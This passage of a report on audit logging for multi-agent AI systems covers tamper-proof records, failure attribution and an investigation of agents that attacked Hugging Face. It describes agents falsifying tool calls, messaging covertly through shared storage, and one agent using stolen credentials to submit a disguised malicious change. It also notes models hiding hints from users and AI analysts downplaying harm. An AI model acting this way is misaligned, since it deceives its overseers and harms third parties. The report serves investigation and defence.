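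Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious program "could insert garbage" into their log. Their guarantee applies only after an event enters the log, so it protects false entries as much as true ones.

*Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that agent harnesses keep of their own activity, includes an experiment on false entries. In 14 runs of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, software added by the researchers could report a failed test as a pass to both the model and the log. The model's account and the log would then agree, so comparing them would not reveal the false report. The researchers also built a separate check from the sandbox's own log of programs' requests to the operating system. This check flagged all 11 runs in which the false report occurred and none of 14 ordinary runs.

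Some false entries are simple mistakes. One category of error in *Hearsay* is harness text that the log attributes to the model, such as a message that the coding agent SWE-agent adds when time runs out. A reader would naturally take this message for the model's own words and might draw conclusions about the model's behaviour. Another is text or tool calls from the model that the harness dropped from the record.

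An entry can also be literally true and still mislead. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window. The firm's policy requires its authorisation server to grant permission for that specific recipient and attachment, and the server has no record of doing so. The log shows only that someone confirmed something under the user's account. The purchasing firm requires a person to approve each report, and the best evidence of that approval would likewise come from the system that grants approvals.

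Agents may falsify records. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the research organisation METR estimated that agents had falsified tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to edit any file its harness can edit, including the log. The software that writes the log (the recorder) should therefore run under an account the agent can't use, preferably on another machine. It should accept new entries but no changes to existing ones, and the signing key should be kept with it. The recorder's location also determines what it can record.

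| Recorder | What it can record | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own account of its actions and reasons | Anything it leaves out or misreports |
| The harness | The requests and results it handles | Its own faults, and changes by an agent that can reach its files |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Requests on their way out and results on their way back | Actions by another route, and what happened inside the tool |
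| The tool or service | The request as it arrived, and what the tool did | The rest of the run, and the provider's own faults |

A gateway is probably the best place for the main log, provided the firm blocks every other route to the tools. Aegis, Nian and colleagues' checkpoint, sits roughly there and adds only a few milliseconds per signed record. The tool provider's log can serve as the second record for the most important actions.

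Moving the recorder outside the agent protects the log from the agent but not from the firm, which usually controls both the agent and the recorder. A supplier in dispute with the purchasing firm would still want the deposits held outside the firm.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that combines many of these techniques. It is an Internet-Draft whose current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, submitted it as an individual, so it is not an Internet Engineering Task Force standard.

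Each record has 12 mandatory fields. They identify the record, the session, the agent and its version, and give the time, the type of action, its details and its outcome. They also give the identifier and fingerprint of the previous record, show how strongly the system has verified the agent's identity, and show whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The model's name and the digital signature are optional, so a log of the supplier run could follow the format and still not show which model produced the lawsuit claim.

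The format also bans raw inputs and outputs from the log, for privacy. The record of the ranking calculation would contain a fingerprint of the five percentages instead of the percentages. An investigator who already had the numbers could check them against the fingerprint, but one who didn't would depend on the firm having stored them separately.

The most useful addition in the August version concerns timing. If software writes a record only after an action, the record can't prove that a permission check came first. Sharif therefore requires any refusal to let an agent act or delegate work to be logged before anything else happens. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, every action that changes something outside the system needs two records, one for the permission and one for the result. A permission with no matching result would show an investigator that the action had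 been interrupted or that its result was missing. But the software fills in the timing field itself, so the field isn't independent evidence. Firms can, but don't have to, add a timestamp from an outside service, which would show that the record existed by a certain time.

The format lets agents with weakly verified identities write their own logs, as long as the log doesn't name anyone else as the recorder. For other agents, Sharif recommends an independent recorder but doesn't require one. He argues that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything, but this seems too optimistic, since a gateway owned by the purchasing firm may serve that firm's interests.

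Every session should end with a closing record that contains a combined fingerprint of the chain and, preferably, a count of the records. Sharif recommends storing the combined fingerprint in a separate append-only system, which would expose a rebuilt chain. Each record's fingerprint is stored in the next record, but no record follows the closing one. Someone could therefore change the count without breaking the chain, unless the firm signs the closing record or stores that record's own fingerprint elsewhere.

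Deletion creates another weak point. When a person has a right to have their data erased, the firm replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original fingerprint. The checking program has to accept this fingerprint because the text needed to recompute it is gone. A firm could use a tombstone to remove an embarrassing record and give privacy as the reason. The log would show the deletion, but an investigator couldn't tell from the log whether the reason was genuine.

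*Agent Flight Recorder* criticises an Internet-Draft on hash-chained agent logs, probably an earlier version of the August draft, for having no evaluation. The August draft also contains mistakes about the rules it is meant to satisfy. It still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, which the EU had already postponed to December 2027 at the earliest, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard, as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. A firm could borrow ideas from the format but shouldn't rely on the draft as a guide to the law.

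### Why recorded reasoning is weaker evidence

When an agent calls a tool, the harness, a gateway and the tool's provider can each record the call, and an investigator can compare their records. There is no second record of the agent's reasoning. A signed log can prove that the model produced a particular explanation at a particular time, but not that the explanation reflects what led to the answer.

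Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted by putting a hint about the answer into a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that models often used such hints without mentioning them. But Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argued in a METR post the same year that the reasoning may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" in this sense.

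The two positions are compatible, because a text that leaves out some influences can still contain a lot that an investigator would not find elsewhere. *Lie to Me* (2026) illustrates this by comparing how often models mentioned a hint in their reasoning and in their answers to the user. The table shows the three models with the largest gaps.

| Model | Mentions the hint in its reasoning | Mentions the hint in its answer |
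|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

An investigator who had only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint, which is a good reason to keep the reasoning in the log. The percentages are approximate because a program produced them by searching for keywords such as "professor" and "grader". A model can also mention a hint without relying on it. And unlike an investigator of a real run, the researchers knew which influence to look for because they had planted it.

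Recorded reasoning is therefore most useful as a lead that other evidence can confirm. If the researcher agent wrote in its reasoning that it took the 44 million from the archive, the vendor's log and the stored copy of the filing can show whether it did. But if the planner wrote that it ignored the anonymous blog post, no other record can confirm that. The investigator would have to rerun the step several times, with and without the post, and see whether the planner still ordered the peer comparison.

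## Can investigators find out what happened from the record?

Even with a complete and accurate log, an investigator may struggle to find the entry that explains a failure. Programs write log entries for other programs to read, and a long run can produce thousands of them. Investigators need entries they can understand, a way to narrow the search, and a way to tell how much of the record is missing.

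### One tool call, raw and readable

The researcher agent's call to the calculation tool might look like this in the log:

```
{"span":"B4","parent":"B1","ts":"2026-03-03T14:06:11Z",
 "agent":"researcher","instr_v":7,"tool":"calc.rank","tool_v":"2.3",
 "args":{"vals":[15,12,10,5,2],"target":1,"order":"desc"},
 "result":{"rank":2,"of":5},"status":"ok"}
```

The same entry, written as a sentence, could read: "At 14:06 on 3 March, the researcher agent used the calculation tool to rank the supplier's 12% fall in revenue against falls of 15%, 10%, 5% and 2% at four other companies, and the tool ranked it second."

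The sentence is clearer partly because it contains facts that the entry lacks. The entry doesn't identify the numbers as falls in revenue or show that the target belongs to the supplier. The person or program that wrote the sentence had to find those facts elsewhere in the trace, and could have got them wrong. Programs usually count positions from zero, so position 1 is the second number, 12. A program that counted from one would attribute the 15% fall to the supplier. Each readable sentence should therefore link to the raw entry behind it.

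In their survey of log analysis, Wang and colleagues describe agent logs as semi-structured. The logging software produces the fixed parts, such as identifiers and parent links, while prompts, documents and messages are free text. A program can turn the fixed parts into sentences with a template, which treats every entry alike. Free text is often too long for a template, so a language model may have to summarise it, and the summary can omit what the investigator needs.

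| Summary of the call | What it hides |
|---|---|
| The researcher used the calculation tool | The figures and the result, so nobody could repeat the calculation |
| The researcher compared the supplier with its peers | That the comparison used a fall of 12% |
| The researcher confirmed that the supplier's fall was the second steepest | That nobody had checked the 12% |

Every summary in the table describes a real event, but "confirmed" is the most misleading word because it treats the agent's result as established.

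A readable tool log should keep all the fields of a useful record, from the acting agent to the outcome, and add the meaning and unit of every argument. It should also include sentences describing refused and failed calls. The log can shorten a long result, such as the text of a 200-page filing, if it marks the cut and links to the full version.

### Who made the decisive error?

Once investigators can read the entries, they have to decide which one matters. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this for them. Its dataset, Who&When, contains logs from 127 multi-agent systems that failed to answer practical questions. An algorithm designed all of the systems except Magentic-One, a general-purpose system with five agents.

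The researchers look for the "decisive error" in each log. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by an agent at step t is decisive if

Z(the run as it happened) = 1 and Z(the same run with that mistake corrected) = 0.

The corrected run keeps everything before step t and adjusts what follows. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

In the supplier run, the decisive error would be the researcher agent's fetch of the older filing, since the restated one would have corrected both the revenue claim and the ranking. But if the writer agent also invented the lawsuit, that was a separate mistake, and the definition allows only one decisive error even though the purchasing firm would want to know about both.

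Three experts labelled the logs by reading them, without rerunning anything, so the labels treated as correct are informed opinions about what would have happened. They spent 84 hours on 184 labelled failures, or about 27 minutes on each. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, which the group settled by discussion.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces a similar benchmark called TraceElephant. Before any discussion, agreement among its experts was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a program disagrees with the labels, its answer may therefore still be defensible.

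Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of giving the log to a language model. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the Magentic-One logs, no method identified the step more than 8.8% of the time, and some did worse than random guessing. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, ran the same three methods on Who&When and identified the step more often.

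| How the model reads the log | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first mistake | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Choosing the half with the mistake, then halving again | 44.1% | 24.0% |

A model given the whole log seems better at identifying which agent was at fault, while one given it in smaller pieces is better at finding the step where the error occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is the coarser task. An agent usually acts many times, so a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. In the supplier run, the researcher took five of the ten relevant actions, so an investigator who knew only that the researcher was at fault would still have to examine all five.

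Tracing a citation error through several agents, as Hirsch and colleagues did, is in one respect easier than tracing a bad decision. A program can compare each sentence with the input the agent received, but a bad decision may have no single text to compare it with.

### Planted errors and their clues

Wang and colleagues review 16 methods for diagnosing failures from logs. Some first narrow the search to one part of the run or one type of mistake. Others learn from runs with deliberately inserted errors, or compare many attempts at the same task to see which actions tend to accompany failure. A method called DoVer changes the suspected message or plan and reruns the later steps. Wang and colleagues consider such reruns the direct way to test a suspected cause, since statistical patterns and past diagnoses only make it more plausible. All 16 methods need a finished log, so none can find the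 fault while the agent is still working.

*VERSE* (2026) reports some of the more encouraging results. The researchers inserted 15 kinds of fault, one at a time, into 297 successful runs and replayed them, so they knew what had caused each failure. Of 3,868 valid insertions, 1,382 made the run fail, and the program produced a diagnosis for 1,354 of these.

| What the program had to identify | Success rate |
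|---|---|
| The type of fault, as its first choice | 62.0% |
| The type of fault, anywhere on its list of candidates | 98.7% |
| The exact step | 36.9% |
| The step or one next to it | 57.3% |

The program had particular trouble pinpointing deletions. After the researchers removed a decisive edit, it identified the exact step only 4.4% of the time but came within one step 87.8% of the time, probably because a missing step has no entry to point to. A short list of candidates and a rough location could still save an investigator a lot of reading.

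The runs in *VERSE* had worked before the researchers inserted one fault, while a real run may contain several mistakes that build on each other. These results therefore do not show that programs' accuracy on real failures rose from 14% to 37%.

Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, also relies on planted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted an error into each successful run and kept only the cases where the outcome changed. This largely avoids relying on expert opinion, but planted errors may leave clues that natural ones do not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such clues in Who&When Pro. A simple program that never checks one step against another could match or beat the language model GPT-4.1 on this dataset.

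On AFTraj, which mixes planted and natural errors, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but did better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones. A firm that bought the classifier for its overall score would probably be disappointed, since complaints concern natural errors.

If the step labelled as the error is usually the last one, a program that always guesses the last step will score well without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore compares each method with the best of three fixed guesses (the first, middle or last step) and credits only the accuracy above that level. If the best fixed guess is correct 30% of the time on some benchmark, a method that scores 35% is only five percentage points better than guessing without reading the log.

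### Where to look in a long log

*CoLFA* (2026) analysed 1,032 failed multi-agent runs and found that reading the log backwards from the end can miss the cause, because an early error may do no visible damage until later agents build on it. The steps it had identified as contributing to the output included the decisive error more often than the most recent steps did. The difference was 52.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, and 28.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. An investigator with a provenance graph should therefore probably follow its arrows back from the output before reading the last log entries in order.

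The log also has to contain enough information to distinguish a cause from its symptoms. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates the origin of a failure from the point where it takes effect, the first visible sign, the later symptoms and the final result. In the supplier run, the failure originates in the older filing and takes effect when the researcher calculates the 12%. The wrong ranking is a symptom. There may be no visible sign, because nothing in the log looks abnormal until someone compares it with the restated filing.

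Recording what each agent received seems to help considerably. *TelemetrySuffBench* notes that TraceElephant's full traces, which include agents' inputs, improved attribution by up to 76.5% over traces with only outputs. If the log contained only the writer agent's output, an investigator could not tell whether the writer had introduced the 12% or copied it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that sometimes no agent is at fault. The researcher in the supplier run turned to the archive because the firm's subscription had lapsed, so the useful fix might be to remind the accounts department to renew it. A benchmark for identifying which agent failed can't record a cause like this.

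The same work advises firms to store a program's suggested cause separately from the conclusion that a named person signs. A tentative automatic label may be enough for a minor fault that the firm only wants to count. A person should draw any conclusion that assigns responsibility within an organisation. Using several programs does not remove the need for a person, because they may all make the same mistake. Given the results above, a supplier seeking compensation would have good reason to reject a conclusion based on a program alone.

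### The records of the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is probably the fullest public test of these problems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They examined the agents' messages and transcripts and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

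The agents left their messages in a shared storage system for software packages. OpenAI's copy of the relevant part contained about 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million had the marker the agents used for communication. Most of these were fragments of files the agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. They could fully decode roughly three quarters of the files, and the rest were incomplete or corrupted. Including entries they could not fully classify, they counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

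Grouping the fragments therefore cut the number of items by a factor of about 17. A firm that counted raw entries would have greatly overestimated how often the agents wrote to one another, and an investigator who read them one by one would have seen mostly meaningless fragments.

The second main source was about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' recorded reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. By matching the messages with the transcripts, the investigators could see who had written a message, who had read it, and what each agent did next.

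The investigators had to rely on reading the record because they couldn't rerun the agents to test a suspected cause directly, as DoVer does. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, and OpenAI's own researchers had no access to it either.

### How the investigators got the right transcripts

OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face or the weaknesses the agents had used. This is a sensible way to start, but it favours agents whose part in the attack is already obvious.

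| Visit | Transcripts | Share of relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| End of July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | About 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | A little over 90% |

During the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data. The full set of messages arrived late on the last day, and the investigators wrote in their first report that they could not draw confident conclusions.

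On the second visit, the investigators sampled 100 messages and tried to find each sender in the transcripts. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the senders of only three of those. OpenAI then did the same for about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It raised its estimate to roughly 30% because the search had probably missed some senders.

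For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every transcript from the incident period that mentioned the place where the agents kept their messages, whether or not the agent seemed to have attacked anyone. The set grew more than fourfold, and the investigators could follow the large joint projects from start to finish. They learned only then that agents had falsified some of their tool calls.

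If the investigation had ended after the first visit, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity. The investigators found the gap because they could check the transcripts against a second record, the messages. A supplier who asks the purchasing firm for "the relevant logs" would also need a second record, such as the data vendor's list of requests, to find out whether the firm had left anything out.

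### Tracing 100 messages to their senders

The investigators repeated the sampling test on the larger set. They drew 100 messages at random from the week of the incident, leaving out the files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the exact action that produced each one.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

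METR's report bases its two estimates on different counts of the same 100 messages. Since 99 of them probably came from agents in the set, the investigators concluded that those agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. But they could see the action itself in only 93 cases, so they estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity. Most of the difference comes from gaps within transcripts. Some broke off before the agent had finished, and others lost a stretch when the agent's working environment restarted. A separate calculation suggested that restarts had removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the result.

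If 93 of 100 sampled messages lead to an action, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97% through chance alone. The estimate covers only activity on the main message board, so it does not show that the investigators had records of 90% of what the agents did that week.

The method takes little effort and would work for other investigations. If the purchasing firm produced 1,000 reports a year, it could draw 100 at random and look for the log entry recording when the writer agent saved each one. Finding entries for only 60 of them would show that the log has serious gaps, and the firm would learn this before anyone needed the log for a complaint.

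### Actions without times

The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time for each run, not the time of each action. OpenAI told the investigators that it didn't have the time and computing power to reconstruct when each action happened. When many agents act at once, an investigator without this information may not be able to tell which of two agents discovered a technique and which copied it.

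The investigators estimated the missing times from steps where the real time appeared, such as when an agent ran a command that printed the date. They assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced in time. For example, if the time was 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, they would estimate 10:10 for step 120, which is a third of the way between them.

To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each one from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours out. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had close neighbours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those between fixed points were accurate to within a few minutes.

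Errors of a few minutes rarely matter, but larger ones can distort the account of what happened. One analysis seemed to show an agent tampering with its transcript before the message board existed. The investigators think the cause was probably a wrong time, a transcript in the wrong order, or an event mistaken for tampering. If OpenAI had stored a time with every action, the investigators would not have needed to do any of this work.

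### AI analysts and their mistakes

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often directed large groups of other agents. The work used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few outside investigators could afford this much analysis without help from the company they were investigating.

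The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators ran 12 automated searches of the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, but did not have time to read or use much of the analysis from three of the searches.

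The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to someone else's code and gave the change a harmless description. The AI analyst's summary reported what the agent did but did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. This omission is a more serious version of the problem with "confirmed" in the summary of the ranking calculation. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

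GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest in its analysis, since about 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on it. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. A model from another company could have provided a useful second analysis, but OpenAI would have had to share its transcripts with a competitor.

METR believes that a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the analysts. The investigation's findings are probably most reliable where a person checked the transcript, and least reliable where they describe how agents generally reasoned or behaved.

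### Messages outside the approved channels

The agents were supposed to work alone, so OpenAI had not given them an approved way to write to each other, and a log of approved messages would have been empty. The agents left text in a storage system that they were allowed to use for another purpose, and other agents found it there. Ordinary monitoring software probably would not have distinguished these messages from other requests to that system.

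A log that is excellent by the usual standards can still miss communication between agents that passes through a storage system. Wang and colleagues' survey has a category for logging methods that capture communication, but it covers only messages between agents, handovers of work, and exchanges through standard protocols, not ordinary tool calls. The identifiers that connect the steps of a trace would not have helped much, because nobody had designed the storage system to pass them between agents.

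The investigators could reconstruct the conversations because OpenAI had kept the contents of the storage system and the agents' complete tool calls, although neither was a message log. OpenAI estimates that the main message board held at least 95% of the unapproved communication within the storage system. METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, though METR's searches suggest that this was a small share of the total.

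A firm that runs several agents should therefore log every place where one agent can write and another can read, including shared folders, databases and temporary storage as well as its intended message channels. It also has reason to keep complete tool calls for high-risk runs, since nobody could have listed in advance where these agents would write.

### When only the text remains

Sometimes an investigator has no log. The purchasing firm may have deleted it, or someone may have copied the report into an email that reached the supplier without any record of its origin. Nian, Cao and colleagues' method hides a signal in the text itself, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part.

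Each agent has its own secret key. Whenever its model chooses the next token, the software uses the key to make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. A reader won't notice the difference, but over a long passage the choices form a pattern that matches one key better than the others. An auditor who holds all the keys gives each token a score x for each agent, and then averages the scores over a window of w tokens:

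f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x(t, a) + x(t+1, a) + … + x(t+w−1, a)].

Here, a is the agent and t is the position where the window starts. If the average is 0.31 for the researcher, 0.04 for the writer and 0.02 for the planner, the passage probably came from the researcher. The program moves the window along the text and looks for points where the agent with the highest average changes.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. In their paper on auditability, Nian and colleagues report this range and then a result of 21.5% to 24.5% with all identifiers removed. The two results measure different tasks, and the original paper shows that the auditor had no names in either test, so the gap between them doesn't show the effect of removing the agents' names.

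| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Conversations among four to six agents | Failed runs from Who&When |
| Task | Name the agent that wrote each token | Name the agent that caused the failure |
| Accuracy with the signal | 82–87% | 21.5–24.5% |
| Accuracy without the signal | 73–77% for the best method that used only the wording | 0–4% |
| Accuracy with the signal and the names in place | Not applicable | 33–54% |

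The second task is harder because the program must identify who wrote each part and then decide whose mistake mattered. Even when every part is labeled with its author, the program succeeds only about a third to a half of the time. Without those names, a program using the signal achieves 45% to 65% of that success rate, while programs without the signal almost always fail. In the first test, the signal adds less than the headline figure suggests, because a program that compared the wording with a profile of each agent already assigned about three quarters of the tokens correctly.

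The signal did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of a small model on two sets of mathematics problems. But the method works only if every agent's operator adds the signal in advance and a trusted auditor keeps the keys. The software has to alter the model's probabilities, which a firm usually cannot do if it rents the model through an online service. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and the researchers did not test it against someone who tries to remove or forge it. The method recovers only the order of the passages in the final text, not which agent gave work to which.

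Nian and colleagues do not regard recovery as a substitute for logging, and the supplier report illustrates why. The writer agent turned the researcher's notes into a new page, so the signal would probably assign the whole page to the writer, including the 12% figure. Without a log, an investigator would have to ask the data vendor for its record of the request to learn that the figure came from an old copy of the filing.
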